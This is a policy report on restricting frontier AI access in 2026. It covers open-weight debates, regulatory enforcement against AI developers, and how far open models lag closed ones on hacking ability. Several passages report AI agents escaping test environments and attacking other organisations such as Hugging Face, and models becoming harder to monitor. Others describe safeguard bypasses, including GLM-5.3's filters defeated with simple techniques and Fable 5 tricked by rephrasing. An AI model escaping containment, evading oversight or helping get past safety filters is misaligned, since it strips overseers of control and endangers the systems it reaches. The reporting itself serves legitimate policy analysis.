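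More models will cross the size threshold soon. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Developers have a reason to publish large models before the catalogue is final, because models that are already public stay exempt. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. These businesses can keep the versions they have downloaded but can't be sure of getting the next one.

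### The case for permitting open models by default

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure can reduce. The essay argues that regulators should weigh how likely and how bad the harm is, and how confident they are in the estimate. It also points out that a model's safeguards are only one protection among many, since banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair software flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of dangerous weapons.

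Its other main argument is that a closed developer can obey a licensing rule or accept liability for misuse because it controls the model, while an open developer cannot control the copies and could face unlimited claims for what strangers do with them. The same rule might therefore stop an open developer from publishing, which would leave everyone dependent on a few companies for an essential technology. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 altered versions of Qwen and 140,000 of Llama. A hospital can run one of these without sending patients' records to anyone else.

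The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 strengthened this argument, because a letter to a developer could not have switched off an organisation's own copy of an open model.

The essay is weaker on the evidence of danger. It claimed that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages, but seven months later Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. By the essay's standard, evidence of such ability could justify restricting an open model that had it, though much of the evidence comes from companies that sell closed models. Waiting for evidence is also riskier when nobody can reverse the release. Özcan and colleagues warn that without advance testing, people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after somebody has misused it.

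### The case for equal or stricter rules

Harris, who used to work at Meta, opposes any exemption for open models. He concluded that nearly every rule he would apply to them also makes sense for closed models, but that closed developers find the rules easier to follow. He thinks open models are harder to make compliant because they are more dangerous. AI Frontiers agrees that they are harder to make compliant, but blames standards built around the practices of closed developers.

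Harris's best argument is that publication can't be undone, so one company's bad decision puts everyone at risk. Licence terms don't help, because criminals and hostile states ignore them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Harris also describes GPT-4Chan, a model that its creator trained to produce hate speech. The hosting site Hugging Face eventually removed it, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,500 times and copies remained available elsewhere.

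Harris wanted to pause open releases until removing a model's safety features cost about as much as training a similar model. Current open models fall far short of this standard. If a model cost $5 million to train and someone could remove its safeguards for $200, removal would have to cost 25,000 times as much to meet it. In practice the pause would have become a ban, and it would not have applied to developers in countries that did not adopt it.

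Harris also proposed registration and licensing for any model that met one of several criteria, including a training cost above $100,000 or more than 10 billion parameters. Those thresholds would now cover many harmless models, although he expected a standards body to adjust them. He accepts that not every open model is a threat, and would let developers publish those they could show to be safe from harmful repurposing.

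The two sides are closer on testing than on anything else. AI Frontiers would accept a duty for developers to get an independent evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and record their reasons for publishing. An open developer can do all of this as easily as a closed one. The two sides disagree about what should happen if the results are unclear. Harris would require the developer to prove that the model is safe, whereas AI Frontiers would require the government to prove that it isn't. The US government has reportedly exempted open models from its pre-release review, which is a looser policy than either side proposes because it requires no testing.

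### Verified downloads and other middle positions

Özcan and colleagues would let a developer publish a model only once credible evidence showed that its risks were manageable. They object that one company can now freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. A common standard would prevent this, but someone would still have to decide how much evidence was enough.

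In Toh and Jain's three-tier scheme, the more capable models in the middle tier might be available as gated downloads, for which users register, prove their identity and accept terms of use. If deliberate fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards, the model would get the narrowest access in its tier, or move up a tier until its developer supplied better evidence.

If downloads were verified, the hospital could still run the model privately and adapt it, and investigators would have a list of everyone who had received the weights. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it gave the first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly.

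The chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking the weights, through theft, carelessness or protest. With 200 recipients, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 2%. With 10,000, it is about 63%. A single leak makes the model available to everyone. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy might help identify the source and deter some leaks, but it would not make leaked weights private again.

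Verified downloads therefore suit models that only a few hundred organisations need, or models whose leak would be unwelcome but not disastrous. For a model that could help cause a catastrophe, even a 2% yearly risk of a leak may be too high, and a hosted service is safer. For a model like R1, which thousands of developers wanted within days, checking identities might have delayed wide distribution by a few weeks.

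Download checks required in one country also don't restrict weights published in another. American and European regulators can't make DeepSeek or Alibaba check who downloads their weights, but China's government could. Under Announcement 48, it would receive notice of each large new release and have a licence to grant. For now, the ministry promises to make that licence automatic for open releases.

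## Who has faced enforcement so far, and why them?

Public authorities have taken at least 20 legal actions over generative AI products and models since 2023. In most of them, the authority suspended a service or sent a company a list of questions. Only two led to a payment that no court has since annulled: Luka's €5 million fine over Replika, and the $100,000 that one operator of undressing websites agreed to pay in San Francisco.

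### The record from 2023 to 2026

The table lists actions in which a public authority used, or claimed to use, a legal power against particular companies over generative AI. It includes formal requests for information, although they are not accusations. It leaves out private lawsuits, rules that apply to everyone, bans on civil servants using an app, and informal requests such as the one that limited the launch of GPT-5.6. The table counts months from the product's launch, or from the complaint, incident or new law that prompted the authority to act.

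| Target | Access channel | Authority and date | Legal basis | Months to action | Outcome by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replika | Consumer app | Garante, Italy, February 2023 | GDPR | 63, from launch | Data processing stopped; €5 million fine in 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Free chatbot | Garante, Italy, March 2023 | GDPR | 4, from launch | Restored in April 2023; €15 million fine annulled |
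| Bing, X and six other services | Search engines, social networks | European Commission, March 2024 | Digital Services Act | No single start | Requests for information |
| 16 undressing websites | Websites | San Francisco city attorney, August 2024 | State unfair competition law | Start unknown | Ten sites gone from California by June 2025; one settlement |
| DeepSeek | App and website | Garante, Italy, January 2025 | GDPR | Under 1, from R1's release | Order to stop processing data |
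| DeepSeek | App | South Korean privacy regulator, February 2025 | Data protection law | Under 1, from R1's release | Downloads suspended for ten weeks |
| DeepSeek | App stores | Berlin data commissioner, June 2025 | Digital Services Act | 5, from R1's release | Decision left to Apple and Google |
| Seven companies with companion chatbots | Consumer apps | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), September 2025 | FTC Act, section 6(b) | 11, from the Florida lawsuit | Study, with no penalty |
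| Grok | Social network and app | Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, January 2026 | National online and telecoms rules | Under 1, from the surge of images | Blocks lifted within weeks |
| Grok on X | Social network | Ofcom, Britain, January 2026 | Online Safety Act | Under 1, from the surge | No finding by October |
| Grok on X | Social network | European Commission, January 2026 | Digital Services Act | Under 1, from the surge | Open |
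| Grok | Social network and app | California attorney general, January 2026 | State law | Under 1, from the surge | Cease-and-desist letter |
| Character.AI | Consumer app | Kentucky attorney general, January 2026 | Consumer protection law | 15, from the Florida lawsuit | Lawsuit filed |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Paid chatbot, API, trusted partners | US Commerce Department, June 2026 | Export controls | Under 1, from launch | Controls lifted after 18 days |
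| More than 30 model providers | Recipients unpublished | EU AI Office, August 2026 | AI Act | Under 1, from the start of its powers | Replies under review |
| OpenAI | Internal tests | California attorney general, September 2026 | No statute named | 2, from the Hugging Face attack | Subpoena; open |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Internal tests and public products | FTC, October 2026 | Consumer protection law | 3, from the Hugging Face attack | Subpoenas; open |
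| ChatGPT | Free chatbot | Eight state attorneys general, October 2026 | Consumer protection law | 46, from launch | Lawsuit filed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Internal tests | EU AI Office, November 2026 | AI Act | 4, from the Hugging Face attack | Replies under review |
| Apple, Google and Meta | App stores, search, social networks | European Commission, December 2026 | Digital Services Act | Under 1, from the new ban | Requests for information |

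Two rows have separate sources. Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information on generative AI and targeted advertising* lists the recipients of the March 2024 letters, which asked about generative AI before a busy election season. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* gives the count of eight states suing over ChatGPT.

Half of the rows come from three episodes: Grok's images, DeepSeek's app and the break-ins by AI agents. Counting rows therefore exaggerates how many companies have attracted attention. The table also can't show complaints that regulators looked at and dropped, which they rarely announce, or changes that companies made after a private conversation. China has no row, perhaps because a service that fails its security assessment or algorithm filing may never become a public case.

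### The AI Office's first information requests

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports that date, quoting Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, on Wednesday 26 August as saying that the Commission had first used its new powers that week. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right if Euractiv reported the news on 26 August.

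The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). It has not published an exact number or a list. Euractiv's figure of more than 30 counts only companies that received the copyright questions, so the total may be slightly higher if some developers received only the safety questions.

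The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
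- how they monitor a model's use after release.

She added that some providers got no request because the Commission had already been talking to them closely for months. A letter is therefore poor evidence of wrongdoing, and some companies that received none may have answered earlier.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the companies were not named because these were simple requests for information and talks were continuing with every company (TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*). On Mondaq's reading of Article 101, a company can be fined for ignoring a request or giving misleading information, while Euractiv describes a second request before a company can be fined for not answering. The Commission can then do its own evaluation of the model, order changes and restrict the model in the EU.

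Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that on Friday 6 November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's break-ins, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the contact to October. The two reports may describe different letters, because cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported a request to the two companies as early as 9 October.

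Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give a full picture. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and she thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Her officials asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that they asked what the companies had changed since the incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

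KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. The Commission has therefore not announced any fine, corrective order or formal investigation under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Some reports in October already said that the AI Office was "investigating", but it was still only asking questions then.

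A formal case would have to address the Act's exemptions for research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The case would then concern a duty the Act places on providers of systemic-risk models, and the Commission would not have to show that a test counts as a release.

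The Commission will probably have plenty of time. Under its draft procedure, it would have five years to impose a fine, and each of six kinds of investigative step would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). If the clock started with the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 and the Commission took such a step in January 2027, the deadline would move from July 2031 to January 2032. Further steps could extend it to July 2036 at the latest.

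### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September. It began before OpenAI's unreleased model went rogue, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026), so the attack on Hugging Face can't have been the original reason.

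On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations later and to make senior executives testify. These details come from one unnamed person, though a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS.

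The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may be considering a deception case. The agency has no law specific to frontier models, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company told customers that it tested its models in sealed environments while its staff knew that the agents kept getting out, the FTC could argue that the claim was deceptive. It would be much harder to argue that the break-in itself deceived a consumer. METR sells no chatbot, but it may be part of the probe because its reports could show what the developers knew.

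No complaint, settlement or penalty had been made public by early December. Even a successful case might not produce a large fine, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

### California and SB 53

California's frontier law, SB 53, had been in force for eleven months by early December, and no public enforcement action had relied on it. The closest is Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation into the Hugging Face attack. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, but its announcement, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), doesn't mention SB 53 and refers only to the AI industry's compliance with "California laws".

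Bonta may be collecting evidence for an SB 53 case, since his office enforces that law. He could ask whether OpenAI followed its own published framework and whether it reported the attack, which the public can't check. But his announcement also claims more broadly that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models even during testing. If a court accepted that as a duty under ordinary state law, it would matter far more than SB 53's reporting deadlines.

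### Maximum penalties side by side

The last column applies each law to an invented company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion.

| Law | Breach | Maximum penalty | For the invented company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Selling a prohibited system, such as an undressing app | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €3.5 billion |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Breaking the rules on labels and disclosure | €15 million or 3% | €1.5 billion |
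| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Misleading a national authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €500 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models, or obstructing the AI Office | €15 million or 3% | €1.5 billion |
| California, SB 53 | Breaking a large frontier developer's duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Breaking a large frontier developer's duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same |

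The higher of the two EU figures applies to a company this large. The New York amounts are the ones the governor's office announced when she signed the law in December 2025. Illinois's SB 315 is left out because it lacks a confirmed figure, but none of its duties has started yet.

California would have to prove more than 1,500 separate violations to match one maximum fine under Article 101. The difference in fines is partly because the state laws mostly punish a missing report, a false statement or a broken promise.

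Maximum fines in Europe are also lower for frontier developers than for mass-market services. A provider that fails to manage its model's systemic risks can be fined at most 3% of turnover, compared with 4% under the GDPR, 6% under the Digital Services Act, 7% for selling an undressing app and 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. Lawmakers have set the heaviest penalties for harms that already have many identifiable victims.

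### Why these companies?

Most cases fit several explanations at once, so the ones that contradict an explanation are more useful than the ones that support it.

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible victims and complaints | Grok, Character.AI, the undressing websites, the eight states' lawsuit | DeepSeek in Italy, Fable 5, the AI Office's copyright questions |
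| An existing legal power | ChatGPT and Replika in Italy, the AI Office's requests, the letters to app stores | Fable 5, where lawyers dispute that the power existed |
| Local presence | OpenAI in California, Anthropic and the Commerce Department | Replika, DeepSeek, and ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 |
| Ease of proof | The copyright questions, Grok | The FTC's demands, the questions about AI agents |
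| Politics | Possibly Fable 5 | Grok, Character.AI |

Harm to victims explains how quickly authorities acted better than it explains whom they acted against. Four sets of authorities acted on Grok within a month because anyone could see the pictures. The companion chatbot cases took longer because the harm happened in private conversations and came to light through a family's lawsuit. DeepSeek is the clearest exception, since Italy's Garante acted within ten days of R1's release without anyone having to show an injury first.

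Visibility matters even more for restricted models. Every action in the table that concerns a developer's internal tests followed an incident that reached someone else's computers. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first made the July breach public. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's systems, the AI Office and the FTC might never have found out.

This also means that companies that disclose incidents can attract more enforcement. Virkkunen told ECO that agents from other companies had caused incidents too, yet the Commission has publicly questioned only OpenAI and Anthropic about theirs. Their break-ins may have been the most serious, but a rival that sees the subpoenas could still conclude that staying silent is safer. Reporting duties counter that incentive only if regulators can discover what a company left out. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls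 on tech giants*, the AI Office now has tools for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on others' models. Whistleblowers are probably the best hope for models that nobody outside the company can use.

An existing legal power is the strongest of the five factors, especially for explaining timing. The AI Office wrote to providers 22 days after it gained the power to do so, and the Commission questioned the app stores on the day the ban on undressing tools took effect. Legal powers are a weak guide to who faces enforcement first, though. The GDPR had applied to Replika for almost five years before the Garante acted. The Fable 5 case also shows that a determined government may act first and argue about its powers later.

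Whether a company has a local office has had little effect on which companies regulators choose. The lack of one helped Italy's Garante in 2023, because the one-stop shop didn't prevent it from acting. The AI Office sent requests to companies around the world, including, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, Chinese ones. A local presence matters more for whether companies comply. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department within hours, while DeepSeek told the Garante that European law didn't apply to it. The AI Act tries to narrow this gap by requiring most foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, which at least gives officials a contact.

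Ease of proof explains the AI Office's copyright questions well. An official can check whether dozens of providers have published a training-data summary by looking at their websites. Safety compliance is much harder to check. The Future Society and other groups complained in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. But an easy case doesn't guarantee a quick decision. The Commission has had public evidence about Grok since January and has still not ruled.

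### How much is politics?

President Trump says that the EU uses its technology laws to target American companies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that he accused the Commission of "robbing" them after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act. The AI Office's record so far gives his complaint little support. The office wrote to more than 30 companies, apparently including Chinese ones, and the two it questioned further had both admitted that their models broke into other organisations. Bloomberg notes that formal probes could worsen relations with Washington. Political pressure could still affect how far the Commission goes, but nothing public shows that it has delayed the probes.

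The evidence from the United States is mixed. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's task force on AI, so the agency is working close to the White House. Ruberry (2026) notes in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that news of the FTC's probe came one day after OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the White House Accord. The investigation was already under way by then, so it is hard to see it as a punishment or a reward for signing.

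State attorneys general have more room to act on their own. Bonta, a Democrat, said in TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* that Trump's support for the industry leaves more of the work to the states. Yet Kentucky's attorney general, who sued Character.AI, is a Republican, and a bipartisan group of colleagues joined Bonta in calling on Congress to regulate large developers. Party may influence how forcefully officials talk about AI, but it does not predict very well which of them sue.

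Campaigners in Europe have their own political aim of getting the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of the group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years". Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in January at the latest. If it waits until then, it will only just act within the first six months, which end on 2 February 2027.

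## Does restricted access work, and who pays for it?

Keeping a capable model away from the public delays the day when anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen partners so that they could repair important software during the delay. This works only if the people who run the software get the repairs before the delay ends. Meanwhile, everyone who isn't a partner has to wait to use the model.

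### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models are a good way to measure the delay, because nobody can filter or withdraw them. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with the history of the leading closed models. It scored them on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On average, the open models were four months behind the closed ones.

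Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical re-runs that allow for noise in the scores. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and the leading closed developers don't release all their best models, so the index can't include the unreleased ones.

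Worry about hacking has driven most of this year's restrictions, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June, on 70 short tasks from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open models released in 2025 had been six to ten months behind the frontier.

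AISI has less confidence in the second result. It has few such networks, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it couldn't hack the next machine or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders. But other estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on hacking, and to the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that open models were about 5.7 months behind on offensive tasks.

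The latest figure is from October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165. Epoch puts the lag at six to seven months, but it seems to count back from October, while AISI counts the time between release dates. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was roughly four to six months behind, so Epoch's figure is not clear evidence that the gap had widened again. Some of the scores also come from only a few tests.

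### How long the Mythos head start lasted

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If it kept to that plan, the weights came out around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the head start is over. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, on a test of attacks against part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts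 with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

The software blogger jyn notes that Anthropic has a financial motive to warn people against open models but thinks the company is right in this case.

Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is dangerous but not equal to Mythos in every respect. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 realistic attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate exercise on finding flaws planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 partly relied on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same. Scores on well-known software may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 would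 do on unfamiliar software.

### The falling price of an old ability

Hacking ability also gets cheaper while defenders are working. AISI compared prices on tasks that an open model and its closed equivalent both solved every time. In one comparison, the price per task fell 60% in four months, from $15.17 with Opus 4.6 to $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In another, it fell 98% in five months, from $12.50 with Opus 4.5 to $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

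The two results differ too much for either to be a reliable forecast. Both also use list prices, which a company can subsidise, and cover only tasks easy enough for the models to solve every time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. This is another example of the access effect, in which more people can afford an ability that only a few companies had before.

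In *Cut Off*, an essay on who will have access to frontier AI, Leicht warns defenders not to take much comfort from falling prices. A model as good as Mythos might be very cheap next year, but Mythos's successor will probably cost more than Mythos did. Criminals can do a lot of damage with a cheap old model if their victims run old software, but defenders who want to stay ahead of the best attackers have to keep paying for the newest model.

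### What four to seven months means for a defender

A hypothetical hospital uses a records system that contains an open-source component. A partner finds a flaw in the component one month after getting the restricted model. The volunteers who maintain the component take two months to write and test a fix, and the company that sells the records system needs another month to include it. The hospital installs updates once a quarter, so it waits up to three months more. The fix therefore reaches the hospital four to seven months after the partner gets the model.

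The hospital is safe if an open model that can find the flaw arrives after seven months. If the model arrives after four, the hospital is exposed for six weeks on average, and it avoids exposure only if its quarterly update falls on the right day.

Defenders also got access at different times. Glasswing's launch partners had 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights were due, and the organisations that joined on 2 June had 87. Those who first got a Mythos-class model when Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June had 80 days, minus the 18 days of the government shutdown, and Fable's filters blocked much of the security work that Mythos could do.

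### What the partners did with the head start

Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Repairing flaws is slower than finding them. Krikorian reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that, by Anthropic's count, the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by late May, and the projects had patched 97 of them.

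The projects patched 6% of the reported flaws in about seven weeks, or 14 a week. At that pace, they would have patched about 280 by the time GLM-5.3 arrived and taken more than two years to finish the list. Their record is probably better than this suggests, because some projects may have received their reports only days before the count, and most of the flaws were not working exploits. Even so, Krikorian concludes that the scarce resource is people who can sort through reports and write fixes.

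Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows what a well-staffed partner can do. It fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in a single release.

Mozilla might have found some of these flaws without a restricted model. Anthropic had already used Opus 4.6 to find 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. The jump from 22 to 271 flaws still suggests that Mythos made a large difference, although the two projects may have involved different amounts of effort.

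Most of these figures come from Anthropic and Mozilla, and both have reasons to present the programme as a success. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) provides an outside check on discovery, reporting in July that disclosures of software flaws had spiked after Mythos. But a disclosure count doesn't show how many computers received the fix.

### A published fix helps attackers too

When Mozilla fixes a flaw, the corrected code is often public before users get the update. An attacker can compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Security researchers call the time between the public fix and the update the patch gap.

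*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use the patch gap without expert help. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, taking at most two days and about $1,000 of computing for each. Visiting a malicious page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, so a criminal's first attack would have cost more than $1,000. None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, refused the requests.

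The successful attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The team also spent around $100,000 on attacks on Chrome, but these failed.

The Firefox result suggests that a head start is not enough to protect defenders. Mozilla was probably among the best-prepared defenders in the world, but an open model could still break into Firefox six months after Mozilla got Mythos. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster, which any software company can do with or without a restricted model.

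### What the restrictions cost

More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, signed an open letter against the June shutdown. According to Krikorian, they called the shutdown reckless and said it took tools away from defenders without removing the risk, since other models had comparable abilities.

Anthropic also showed the research behind the order to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". According to an article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Fable 5 refused to review code for security flaws but complied when the researchers told it to "fix this code". Defenders make such requests every day. But a fix can also show an attacker where the flaw is, as the Firefox experiment demonstrated, so the officials' concern had some basis. Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the paper, and the government has not published its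 own assessment.

**Allied and middle-power governments.** *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, expects episodes like the June shutdown to push countries towards building their own models and relying on open-weight ones. A group that includes BAE Systems and Thales UK plans what it calls Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If RUSI is right, each restriction on American models means the next one will affect fewer people.

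But building a rival is expensive. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Leicht therefore suggests that allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If a company broke its promise, the host country could cut off the power.

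Leicht describes security start-ups finding only a limited selection of US corporations on the list of Glasswing partners. He expects most small companies to get frontier models late and inside another company's product, while the few start-ups that can afford lawyers and lobbyists get direct access. Security is only part of the reason. Each additional user also takes up scarce chips, so a developer that is short of them has less reason to serve small customers.

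Independent researchers who test models for safety need deeper access as the models improve, but there is no agreement on how much is enough. RUSI notes that the EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. Some security researchers in the developers' own access programmes told RUSI's author or others in the field that they don't know exactly what kind of access they have been given.

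These burdens tend to fall on the same people. A large American security company may get the model early, advertise that it was chosen and use what it learns to win customers from a start-up that was left out. RUSI thinks being a trusted partner of the US government could itself become a commercial advantage.

### The case for restriction

If it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, waiting delays some users' access by a few months, while publishing its weights too early could do other people much greater, permanent harm. The wait also helps the slowest defenders most. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

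But the hospital never got Mythos, so it depends on partners repairing the software it uses. The open-source tally suggests that many of those repairs would not have been ready in time. Restricting American models also did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

Supporters can accept both points and still want the delay. Partners repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox alone, and without the delay attackers could have looked for the same flaws at the same time. On this view, the poor patching record is a reason to pay more maintainers and add more partners, and restriction would be worthwhile even if it protected only part of the world's software.

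### The case for broad access

Krikorian argues that defenders outnumber attackers and cooperate better, so giving everyone the same tool helps defenders more. A partner list of 200 organisations will also miss most of the world's software. The engineer who knows an obscure hospital system or a regional bank's payment program usually works for an organisation that no AI developer would think to invite.

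Restricting one company's model may also achieve little if its competitors have similar models. GPT-5.5 went on general sale 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and AISI found that it completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Broad access to open weights also helps protect users against a shutdown like the one in June. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

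Critics can answer that having many defenders matters only if they can turn reports into installed fixes. Maintainers have patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, so they don't need another thousand reports. GPT-5.5 was also on general sale with OpenAI's safeguards, so a criminal had to get past those first, which is not true of GLM-5.3.

Much of the case for broad access therefore supports selling hosted models widely, as Anthropic does with Fable, more than it supports publishing weights. The Hugging Face example is the exception, because a hosted model can always be withdrawn. Hosted models can also be misused. RUSI mentions Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

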